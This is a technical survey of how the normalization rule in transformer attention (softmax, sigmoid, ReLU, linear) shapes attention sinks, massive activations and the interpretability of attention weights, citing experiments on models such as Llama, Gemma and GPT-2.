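# How the normalization of attention affects what language models learn and how readable they are

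## How attention turns scores into weights, and what it means to read them

A language model uses attention to move information from one part of a text to another. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. At each position, an attention layer scores every available token for relevance, turns the scores into weights, and adds up the tokens' contents in proportion to the weights. Turning scores into weights is called normalization. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that most language models still follow, and used the softmax function for this step. Softmax produces positive weights that sum to one.

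Several other rules drop the requirement that the weights sum to one, often to reduce computation. Softmax needs an exponential for every score and a sum over the whole text, and *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* (2023) describes that sum as an obstacle to running the computation in parallel. The rule also matters for interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained model does internally, because weights that sum to one are easily read as a record of how much the model relied on each part of the text. Vaswani and colleagues mentioned interpretability as a side benefit, writing that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models". How far that holds depends on the rule and on what one counts as reading a model.

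### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. That result stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

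An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query belongs to the token that receives information, while the key and the value belong to a token that supplies it. The attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Vaswani and colleagues divided this score by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in a key, because they suspected that large scores push softmax into a region where the training signal almost vanishes. If the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d. Their keys had 64 coordinates, so under this assumption the division reduces the typical size of a score from 8 to 1. Below, "score" means the scaled value.

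A model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens, so a causal mask removes them from the sum. Softmax implementations usually do this by setting those tokens' scores to minus infinity, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, and softmax gives it a weight of exactly one, whatever its score.

The head then adds up the weighted values, multiplies the total by an output matrix and adds the result to the receiving token's stream. The original transformer paper instead describes joining the outputs of all the heads end to end and multiplying them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that the two descriptions are equivalent. The large multiplication runs faster, but the sum of independent heads is easier to think about. They expect that the most readable form of a computation will usually differ from the most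 efficient one. Changing the normalization goes further than choosing between equivalent forms, because it changes the computation itself.

Elhage and colleagues also split a head into two parts. Queries and keys determine where the head reads from, and values and the output matrix determine what it moves. For a given weight, a source token's effect on the output depends only on that token. But under softmax, the weight itself depends on every other token in view, because softmax divides by a sum that includes all their scores. Source tokens therefore affect each other within a head only through this sum.

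### One formula for the different rules

Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, wrote attention in a general form that allows any non-negative measure of similarity between a query and a key. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, treated the divisor as a separate choice. In simplified notation:

output = (1/Z) × Σ f(score) × value

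The sum runs over all tokens up to the current one. A token's attention weight is f(score)/Z, where Z is the normalizer. Each rule is a choice of f and Z.

In softmax attention, f is the exponential and Z is the sum of all the exponentials. A variant adds a sink term to Z, which is an extra exponential that belongs to no token. The token weights then sum to less than one, and the remaining weight adds nothing to the output. Gu and colleagues trained a version in which each head has one extra learned key, with its value fixed at zero. The size of the sink term varies from token to token because it depends on the dot product of the extra key with each token's query.

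Sigmoid attention uses f(s) = 1/(1 + e^−s), which rises from 0 to 1, and sets Z to 1. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues, 2024) presents it as a drop-in replacement for softmax. ReLU attention keeps positive scores and sets negative ones to zero, and its Z is usually the number of tokens. *Replacing softmax with ReLU in Vision Transformers* reports that image models needed this division to come close to the accuracy of softmax. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) uses a causal version that divides by the number of tokens so far. The weights are then non-negative, and their sum is on the order of one if the scores are moderate. Because this Z depends only on the number of tokens, one token's weight still does not depend on another token's score. Here, "normalization-free attention" means attention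 with this independence, even if it includes a division.

Linear attention leaves out the exponential. In the simplest version, f(s) = s and Z = 1. This lets the model reorder the multiplications and add up products of keys and values in a fixed-size memory, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Linear attention can still be normalized. Katharopoulos and colleagues first pass each query and key through a function that makes all their coordinates positive (x + 1 for positive x, e^x otherwise), take the dot product of the results, and divide by the sum of those products. Their weights are therefore positive and sum to one, as under softmax. Exact softmax attention can't be computed this way, because the function needed to reproduce the exponential has infinitely many coordinates.

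The general formula fits their version a little awkwardly, because the score has to be the dot product of the transformed query and key. The original dot product doesn't determine the similarity. The queries (1, −1) and (0, 0) both have a dot product of zero with the key (1, 1), but after the transformation the similarities are about 4.7 and 4.

To see how much the rules differ, suppose three tokens are in view, with scores of (2, 0, 0) in one case and (−5, −5, −5) in the other.

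| Rule | f(s) | Z | Weights for (2, 0, 0) | Weights for (−5, −5, −5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | e^s | sum of e^s | 0.79, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.33 each |
| Softmax with a sink term of 1 | e^s | 1 + sum of e^s | 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.007 each |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^−s) | 1 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.007 each |
| ReLU, divided by length | max(0, s) | 3 | 0.67, 0, 0 | 0 each |
| Linear, no normalizer | s | 1 | 2, 0, 0 | −5 each |

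A score of zero has a different effect in nearly every row. Under sigmoid, it gives a token a weight of one half, so a thousand tokens with scores near zero would have a total weight of about 500. A sigmoid head therefore has to keep the scores of irrelevant tokens well below zero. Plain linear attention can have negative weights, which subtract a token's value from the output. Dividing by the sum is then risky, because positive and negative terms can cancel and leave a sum near zero. For similarity functions that can go negative, Gu and colleagues divided by the absolute value of the sum or by 1, whichever was larger.

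Transformers also contain layer normalization, which is easily confused with attention normalization because the names are similar. Layer normalization rescales a single token's vector according to the size of its coordinates, whereas attention normalization works across tokens. In the common variant RMSNorm, the model divides the vector by the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates, so (3, 4) becomes roughly (0.85, 1.13), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The two normalizations are separate, and the sigmoid models that Gu and colleagues trained without an attention normalizer still used RMSNorm.

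### What softmax cannot express

In the table softmax gives the scores (−5, −5, −5) a third of the weight each. It would do the same for (0, 0, 0) or (100, 100, 100). Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every exponential by e^c, and it multiplies their sum by e^c as well, so the factor cancels:

e^(s + c) / Σ e^(s + c) = e^s / Σ e^s

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so the scores (2, 0, 0) and (−3, −5, −5) both give weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. For the second set, sigmoid gives 0.047, 0.007 and 0.007, softmax with a sink term of 1 gives almost the same weights as sigmoid, and ReLU gives zeros.

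No set of scores can make all the softmax weights small, so softmax can rank the tokens in view but cannot express that none of them is relevant. The head can still output almost nothing if it puts its weight on a token whose value vector is tiny. Trained models often do this, usually with the first token, and such a token is called an attention sink.

The shared denominator also means that a token's softmax weight can change when only another token's score does. If the third score in (2, 0, 0) rises to 2, the first token's softmax weight falls from 0.79 to 0.47, while its sigmoid weight stays at 0.88. Someone comparing the two softmax weights might conclude that the first token had become less relevant to the head. But a softmax weight of 0.79 guarantees that no other token has more than 0.21, whereas a sigmoid weight of 0.88 may be one of hundreds just as large. It isn't obvious which kind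 of weight is easier to read.

### Do attention weights explain the output?

The argument over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions began with models simpler than today's. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, mostly studied recurrent networks, which read a text word by word in both directions and produce one vector per word. A single softmax attention layer then takes a weighted average of those vectors, and the model predicts from that average. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain the prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews from IMDB, the rank correlation between the weights and a measure based on gradients (how much the output shifts when a word's input shifts slightly) averaged 0.37, where 1 would be perfect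 agreement. On a set of newsgroup posts it was around 0.1. In one negative review, the attention fell mainly on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace constructed other weights that fell on "was" instead, and the model's output stayed at 0.01.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted weights instead of replacing them. In classifiers whose last attention layer weighs the sentences of a document, they compared removing the top-weighted sentence with removing a random one. On each of four datasets, the model's decision stayed the same after either removal in 84 to 90 percent of test cases. When only one removal changed the decision, it was usually that of the top-weighted sentence, so the weights carry information. But in ten of 16 models, ranking sentences by gradients instead of weights flipped the decision with fewer deletions in more than half of the test cases. Serrano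 and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, without using the network that normally computes them. An average IMDB review has 179 words and the prediction is a single number, so we should expect some other set of weights to give the same answer. A second explanation also doesn't make the original one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks hardly needed attention. On one news dataset, a model with equal weights on every word scored 0.960 out of 1, compared with 0.964 with learned weights.

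They then ran a fairer test by training whole models to match the original predictions with different weights. This worked, so the original criticism still holds in a weaker form. They also tried the weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. On IMDB, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the adversarial ones. The learned weights therefore contained real information about the words, though on one medical dataset the adversarial weights did just as well. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer to the overall question depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to people, or a faithful one, which describes what the model actually did.

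A less famous result from Jain and Wallace may be the most useful one for language models. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that does not mix words, the correlation on IMDB rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This suggests that much of the trouble arises before the attention layer. The weights may correctly show which positions the layer read from, but the vectors at those positions already contain information from elsewhere. Transformers stack many attention layers, so the same problem applies to all but the earliest. Direct evidence from modern models came late, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. It also notes that the early studies mostly used encoder models in classification tasks.

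### Large weights on small vectors

Apart from mixing, attention weights can also mislead because a head moves the weight times the value vector, and value vectors differ in length. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) gives the example of a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20, which contributes twice as much as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. The paper also found that in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, tokens with little attention weight can have much longer value vectors.

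*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect in BERT, a model that fills in masked words. Earlier work had found that BERT's heads give very large weights to [SEP], a marker that separates passages and has no content of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each weight by the length of the vector it applies to, measured after the output matrix, and most of this apparent attention disappeared. Large weights on [SEP] tended to fall on short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. They take this as support for the idea that BERT performs a no-op, meaning that a head adds almost nothing to the stream at that position. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors, not smaller weights. A word's frequency rank correlated at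 0.75 with vector length and at 0.06 with attention weight.

Direction matters as well as length, because value vectors can cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, combine all three factors:

contribution = weight × (length of value / length of output) × cosine of the angle between value and output

Here "value" again means the vector after the output matrix. The tokens' contributions sum to one, and a token whose weighted value points against the output has a negative contribution. For example, if a head puts a weight of 0.8 on the vector (0.1, 0) and 0.2 on the vector (0, 3), its output is (0.08, 0.6), and the token with 80 percent of the weight contributes less than 2 percent of the output.

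Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens by contribution or by a simpler measure, set the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens to zero, and recorded how much worse the model predicted the text. Contributions were best at identifying which tokens mattered to the prediction, and raw attention weights were worst. The main comparison left the value vectors of sink tokens unchanged, because zeroing them disproportionately lowers the scores of the attention-based measures.

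Contributions sum to one by construction, even in a sigmoid head whose attention weights sum to 0.02. A head that does almost nothing will therefore still appear to have contributors, so comparing normalization rules also requires checking the length of each head's output vector.

### Four measures of legibility

Part of the disagreement comes from using one word for several properties. Legibility is how easily and faithfully a person can work out what a mechanism in a model does. It has at least four measures, and a change in one may not come with a similar change in the others.

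One measure is whether the weights show where information came from. Most of the dispute described above is about this measure, which value vectors complicate under every normalization rule.

A head can pass that test and still be hard to describe if it copies names in one context and matches brackets in another. So it also matters whether a head has one role. Vaswani and colleagues saw heads that clearly performed different tasks, but Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in their review of the field, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, that a single head can serve several functions depending on context. A researcher who knows that such a head is important does not know from that alone which of its functions matters.

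Readability also depends on the size of the circuit, the subset of components and connections that carries out one behavior. If five heads are enough to explain how a model completes a certain kind of sentence, a person can check each of them, but checking five hundred would be hopeless even if each one looked simple. Circuit size is easy to count, but the count depends on how much of the behavior the circuit must reproduce.

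The remaining measure is whether an intervention confirms the reading. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component to see what changes. Zero ablation replaces a head's output with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the head's average output over a dataset. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) rates each head by the average length of its output vectors, then tests its causal role with zero ablation. Patching is more specific. A researcher runs the model on two texts that differ in one respect, such as a character's name, and copies a component's output from one run into the other. If the prediction switches to the other name, that component carries information about the name.

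Both methods can mislead. Kadem and Zheng warn that zeroing a head can put the rest of the model into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so that the damage reflects that state rather than the head's importance. An important head can also look dispensable because backup heads take over its work. And ablation mostly tests whether a component is necessary, not whether it is sufficient.

Softmax normalization complicates interventions on single weights. If a researcher deletes one weight, the rest no longer sum to one. Rescaling changes all of them, while leaving them unchanged gives the model a total that softmax never produces. Serrano and Smith rescaled, because otherwise the layer's output would have shrunk toward zero in a way that never happened in training. Sigmoid and ReLU attention need no rescaling, because the other weights do not depend on the deleted one and their total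 already varies from token to token.

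## Softmax language models and the attention sink

Most current interest in attention sinks began with an engineering problem in 2023, three years after Kobayashi and colleagues described the heavy weights on BERT's [SEP] marker.

### How the sink came to light

When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. Keeping only the most recent tokens limits this growth. Xiao, Tian and colleagues tested this in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) by running Meta's open model Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The perplexity was 5,158 when they kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when they kept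 the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

The first four tokens of a book contain little that helps predict a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with four line breaks, the perplexity rose only to 5.60, so the positions evidently mattered more than the words in them. Attention maps of the smaller Llama-2-7B showed heavy weight on the first token in all layers above the bottom two.

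Deleting these tokens does so much damage because it shrinks the softmax denominator. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.8. Deleting it cuts the denominator to a fifth of its size and makes every other weight five times as large. A head that had been adding little to the residual stream now adds a large mixture of the remaining tokens' values. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks and attributed them to the requirement that the weights sum to one. They suggested that the first tokens become sinks because every later token can attend to them.

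Some models need more than one sink. Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 11.88 with one initial token kept in memory and 9.59 with four. Xiao and colleagues suspected that this happens when training texts begin at arbitrary points, so that no particular token reliably comes first. When they trained small models with a learned placeholder token at the start of every text, the models needed only that token as a sink.

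### Measuring sinks

Gu and colleagues turned the visual pattern into a number. For each head, they average the weight that the first token receives from every position in a text of 64 tokens. The head counts as having a sink if this average exceeds 0.3, and the sink rate is the share of such heads in the model:

sink rate = (number of heads with average weight on the first token > 0.3) / (number of heads)

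A head that spread its weight evenly would average only about 0.07. The threshold is still a convention, since Gu and colleagues found no principled way to choose it. The rate also tends to fall as the text gets longer, so rates can be compared only between texts of the same length.

By this measure, 99 percent of the heads in Llama-3-8B have a sink, as do 97 percent in Mistral-7B and 77 percent in GPT2-XL. Sinks appear even in a model with 14 million parameters, and training a model to follow instructions hardly changes the rate. Sinks seem to depend little on the meaning of the text, since 91 percent of heads in Llama-3-8B still have one when the input is random tokens.

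When a text consists of one token repeated 64 times, the sink rate in the Llama and Mistral models drops to zero. These models use position only to compute attention scores. Averaging identical values returns the same value, so every copy of the token has the same vector as the first. The copies are then equally good sinks, and the attention weight spreads over them. GPT-2 adds position information to the vectors themselves, which keeps the first copy distinct, and its largest version still has a sink rate of 62 percent.

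### The first token as a key bias

One might expect the first token to attract weight because it has a very long key. In Llama-3-8B, Gu and colleagues found nearly the opposite. From an early layer on, the first token's vector in the residual stream is far longer than those of other tokens, but its keys and values are shorter than average. The explanation lies in the angle. A dot product can be written as

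query · key = length of query × length of key × cosine of the angle between them

and the first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens. For example, a query of length 10 and an ordinary key of length 10 with a cosine of −0.1 have a dot product of −10. A first-token key of length 3 with a cosine of 0.6 reaches 18. Because this happens for most queries, the key acts as a bias, which is a roughly constant amount that the first token receives whatever the text says. The short value then limits what the head adds to the stream.

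To test this, Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting the word embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. The standard version had a sink rate of 18.18 percent. They also trained a version that gave each head an extra learned key whose value was fixed at zero. In that version, 73 percent of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. The loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, was almost unchanged (3.72 instead of 3.73). Adding a learned value without a key had almost no effect on the sink rate.

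Heads' use of the extra key as a sink also depended on the value attached to it. When that value had a fixed length of 20 in one direction, only 1.5 percent of heads still used the key as a sink, and 26 percent had a sink on the first token again. So heads put their spare weight where it has little effect on the output, and they stop using a position whose value changes the output too much. This is the best evidence that sinks serve as no-ops. A value of exactly zero worked as well as any, so the sink doesn't have to contribute anything to the output.

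A head in Gemma 7B, a trained open model from Google, shows the same behavior. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a first-layer head that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise to the marker that opens the text. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest. The weight on the marker is therefore best read as a measure of how inactive the head is, not of how much it relies on the marker. This correction is simple once the sink token is known, but without it, ranking tokens by weight usually makes the marker look most important when it contributes little.

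The sink does not have to be the first token. When Gu and colleagues put one fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, about 69 percent of heads had a sink on that token and none had one on the first. Sinks still appeared when the model represented position differently or had no explicit position information.

### Swapping the attention rule

Gu and colleagues then changed the attention rule in the same small models. The table gives their main results. A kernel is a function that the model applies to each query and key before taking the dot product. "Elu" stands for the function that Katharopoulos and colleagues used to make coordinates positive.

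| Rule | Normalizer | Sink rate | Weights measured | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | sum of exponentials | 18.18% | actual | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | none | 0.44% | proxy | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid | sum of sigmoids | 30.24% | actual | 3.74 |
| Elu applied to the score | none | 0.80% | proxy | 3.69 |
| Linear, elu kernel | sum of similarities | 53.65% | proxy | 4.19 |
| Linear, no kernel | none | 0.00% | proxy | 3.99 |
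| Linear, learned kernel | absolute sum, at least 1 | 0.19% | proxy | 3.85 |
| Linear, learned kernel | none | 0.74% | proxy | 3.91 |

The two sigmoid models apply the same function to the score and differ only in whether they divide by the sum. The one that divides has sinks in 30 percent of heads and the other in almost none, so the normalizer itself affects whether sinks form. The exponential is not necessary for sinks, since linear attention with the elu kernel also has them and never takes the exponential of a score.

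A normalizer alone isn't enough to produce sinks either. The learned kernel, which can produce negative similarities, gave almost no sinks with or without a normalizer. Negative weights may let attention do nothing without a sink, because the values can cancel. Sinks appeared in the models whose weights were non-negative and summed to one. Gu and colleagues conclude that sinks stem "at least partially" from the way softmax makes each weight depend on the other scores. The evidence for linear attention is weaker than the table suggests, because some combinations failed to train. There is no unnormalized elu model for comparison, and the normalized one was a poor language model, with a loss of 4.19.

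Without a normalizer, attention weights do not sum to one, so a threshold of 0.3 has no clear meaning. Gu and colleagues therefore computed proxy weights after training, purely for measurement, by dividing each weight by the sum of the weights (or of their absolute values). This division can hide a preference for the first token. If a sigmoid head gave the first token a weight of 0.9 and every other token 0.2, the first token's average proxy weight over 64 tokens would be about 0.2, too low to count as a sink. The division does not change the normalized elu kernel's weights, which already sum to one. The first token's vector was also not unusually large in the models without sinks, and this check does not depend on the proxy.

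The sink rate of a softmax model also depends on training details that have nothing to do with normalization. Gu and colleagues kept softmax but multiplied all its weights by a constant. The sink rate rose to 29 percent when the weights summed to two and fell to 3.6 percent when they summed to 0.1, even though the weights depended on each other as much as before. Gu and colleagues showed that this rescaling is equivalent to changing the learning rate and the initial size of certain parameters. In sigmoid models without a normalizer, the sink rate stayed below 1 percent under every learning rate and weight decay they tried.

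The difference persisted in models with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.11 percent with softmax and 2.46 percent with unnormalized sigmoid, again on proxy weights. The sigmoid model had a slightly higher loss, 3.10 compared with 3.07 (a perplexity of about 22.2 compared with 21.5), whereas sigmoid had been slightly better in the small models. Two sizes are too few to tell whether sigmoid falls behind with scale. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) have since confirmed the main effect in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*. When they replaced softmax with sigmoid before training, the weight on the first token fell sharply.

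### Training length and weight decay

Sinks are absent at the start of training. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, they appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 out of 20,000 and then became more common. They also required varied data. In models trained for the same number of steps on only 50 or 100 million distinct tokens, the sink rate stayed below 1 percent.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in much larger experiments. In their Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, doubling the training data from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised the sink rate, measured the same way, from 46 to 63 percent. They describe the rate as a good indicator of how well training has gone. But Gu and colleagues trained a small model four times as long at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and it reached a lower loss than the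 standard one (3.67 instead of 3.73) with a sink rate of only 6 percent.

Weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each training step, raises the sink rate up to a point. In the small models, the rate was 15 percent without weight decay, 18 percent at the usual setting of 0.1 and 41 percent at 0.5. At 5.0, the sinks vanished, but the loss of 5.24 shows that the model had hardly learned anything. In the 7-billion-parameter models, adding weight decay of 0.1 raised the rate from 34 to 46 percent.

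Head size had a stronger effect. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found a sink rate of 4 percent with 8 coordinates per head and 46 percent with 128. They reason that a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from the other keys.

### Massive activations

The first token's vector is long because a few of its coordinates are very large. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest value in a middle layer of Llama-2-7B was about 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. For a short text, at most four of the layer's roughly 40,000 values were this extreme. These values, which the paper calls massive activations, always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break.

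They then edited these values in the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero made the model's perplexity infinite and lowered its average accuracy on five sets of questions from 69 to 37 percent. Setting them to their averages over other texts changed almost nothing. Zero ablation and mean ablation therefore give opposite impressions of how much these values matter. The model fails without them, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

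RMSNorm links massive activations to attention sinks. If one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate vector is 2,600 and the rest are around 0.2, the root mean square is about 41. Dividing by it leaves the large coordinate at 64 and the others at about 0.005. This removes almost all the differences between such tokens, so the attention layer receives nearly the same vector for each of them. The head can then learn one fixed key direction that attracts most queries. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that in Llama-2-7B, attention concentrated on the tokens with massive activations starting in the layer right after those activations appeared.

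The values come mainly from one or two early feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these layers respond to one direction in their input and roughly square its strength. A layer near the end of the model cancels the values by adding others of the opposite sign. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the trigger to a single input coordinate, whose position is fixed for each model.

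Massive activations also cause practical problems. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that in Google's Gemma 3 they exceeded 65,536, the limit of a common 16-bit number format, and led to infinite values and failed training updates.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks depend on massive activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) argues that sinks result from massive activations rather than from softmax, because sinks consistently appear in later layers than massive activations. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) found that massive activations appeared two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before it in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama.

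However, this order only shows how sinks form in a particular model. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models in which massive activations could not easily form. In their standard model, the largest activation was 3,818 and the sink rate was 46 percent. An extra normalization at the output of each layer reduced the largest activation to 520 but the sink rate only to 45 percent. When they replaced RMSNorm with a function that limits each coordinate separately, the largest activation was 153 and the sink rate rose to 61 percent. Neither change increased the perplexity. Sinks can therefore form without massive activations, which are one way to give the first token a distinctive key. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) also describes an experiment in which weakening the training signal that passes through the values suppressed massive activations but not sinks.

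There is better evidence for the opposite dependence, that massive activations depend on sinks. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, removing the normalizer from sigmoid attention eliminated both. Adding the extra key with a zero value also eliminated massive activations, but only moved the sinks from the first token to that key. These results suggest that the constraint on the weights makes sinks useful, and that massive activations help turn ordinary tokens into sinks. Training settings can still change the two in opposite directions. Without weight decay, the largest activation in the 7-billion-parameter models more than tripled, to 12,275, while the sink rate fell.

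### Why the first token?

The sum-to-one constraint explains why a head needs a sink but not why the sink is usually the first token. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to the first token's visibility to all later tokens. Li and colleagues propose a more specific mechanism. The first token can attend only to itself, while every later token receives an average of several values. Averaging reduces variation (the mean of ten independent values has a tenth of the variance of one), so the first token's attention output varies more than the others. Early feed-forward layers then amplify this difference into massive activations.

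They tested the idea by changing the mask in Llama-2-7B so that the token at index 10 could attend only to itself, and that token became a new sink. They could also create a sink by amplifying the difference between the token's attention output and the average output, but not by only increasing the length of the output vector. Periods and line breaks may become sinks in a similar way. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the earliest layers, so they receive little information from other tokens.

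This can't be the only way a sink forms, since sinks moved to the second or third position when Gu and colleagues placed a fixed token there. A token that is the same in every text is easy to recognize even after some averaging. The two findings are consistent if a sink can form on any token the model can reliably distinguish from the rest.

Li and colleagues also suppressed sinks while keeping softmax, by adding an RMSNorm to each head. They present this as support for their account, but it also fits the no-op account. RMSNorm rescales a head's output to a standard size, so attending to a token with a tiny value vector no longer makes the output tiny.

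### Rival explanations

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 studies and describes several explanations for sinks. Many of these explanations are compatible, because some concern the constraint that creates a need for sinks, and others concern the numerical mechanism or the benefit to the model. The no-op account has the strongest experimental support, since relaxing the constraint has repeatedly reduced sinks. Su and colleagues note that the no-op account still does not explain how sink tokens come to have such small values during training.

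A related view is that the head uses the sink to add a constant bias to its output, and not merely to avoid adding anything. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the sink tokens add nearly the same vector to the output at every position. But the loss was no worse in small models when the extra key had a value of zero, which is evidence against the stronger claim that heads need a nonzero constant.

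*What are you sinking?* (2025) argues for geometric anchoring, the idea that a model needs stable reference points to relate the vectors of different tokens to each other, and that sinks provide them. Some work in the survey supports this by showing that the sink's vector keeps almost the same direction across layers while other tokens' vectors gradually turn toward it. But a vector dominated by two huge, constant coordinates would keep its direction whatever its function, and Su and colleagues describe most of the evidence as correlational. The sigmoid models are also a difficulty for this account, since they predict text about as well without a sink. If the account is right, they need some other reference point, and nobody seems to have identified one.

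Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks limit how much information mixes between tokens. Each attention layer averages vectors, and after many layers the tokens could become too similar to tell apart. A head that attends to the sink mixes in very little. To test this, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the marker at the start of the text. This supports the claim that sinks reduce mixing in Gemma, but it is weaker evidence that models learn sinks for that reason, because removing a token that so many heads rely on also puts the model in an abnormal state.

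Barbero and colleagues' account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. They report support for both predictions, including sinks in about 80 percent of heads in Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its family. But of the five model families that Gu and colleagues compared, only Pythia showed more sinks at larger sizes. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that raising the maximum training length from 256 to 4,096 tokens increased the sink rate only from 42 to 46 percent. When they trained the model only on predictions with at least about 1,000 tokens of context, the rate fell to 13 percent, and with a minimum of about 2,000 it was close to 1 percent. If long contexts were the main reason for sinks, training only on long contexts should hardly have removed them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text and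 ignore the rest.

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports sinks in Mamba, a type of model that replaces attention with a running memory and has no softmax. The weight on the first token grew with depth and exceeded the weight on every other position. Mamba does not compute attention weights, so the paper derives equivalent ones from the model's internal equations and adapts Gu and colleagues' metric to them, which makes the numbers hard to compare with those for transformers. Still, the results suggest that something other than a sum-to-one constraint can favor the first token.

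In Gu and colleagues' small models, the extra key fully replaced the first token as the sink. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) later found that a learned sink term absorbed the weight in some heads, while the first token remained the main sink in others.

Researchers disagree about whether removing sinks hurts performance. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that eliminating them consistently made performance worse, while weakening them moderately improved it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used learned gates on the attention output to train models with very few sinks, and saw no measurable loss in language modeling. The results may differ because the gated models learned another way to switch heads off from the start of training. A model with plain softmax may have no such alternative, and *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks are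 necessary for certain tasks.

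## A task that softmax attention cannot solve without a sink

The experiments so far show that softmax models tend to form sinks, but this tendency could be a side effect of training. A task that a softmax head cannot do without a sink would be stronger evidence. Two heads in real models suggest what that task might be.

### Two heads that switch on and off

One is the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B described above, which *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) first analyzed. Barbero and colleagues compare it to an if-else statement because it acts only after an apostrophe and otherwise adds very little.

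In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a head that responds to the type of text instead. Head 25 of layer 16 in Llama-2-7B spreads its attention in varied patterns on GitHub code, but puts its weight on the first token on Wikipedia text. When they set the head's values to zero, the model predicted code much worse and Wikipedia text about as well as before. So this head shows the sink pattern on text where it has little effect on the model's predictions.

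A toy task with 64 characters reproduces the behavior. Usually the next character depends only on the current one, but after a "t", an "e" or a space, the sequence repeats the character that came just before that "t", "e" or space. In a trained one-layer transformer, the feed-forward layer predicted the usual transitions and the attention head did the copying. When the current character didn't call for copying, the head attended to the opening marker.

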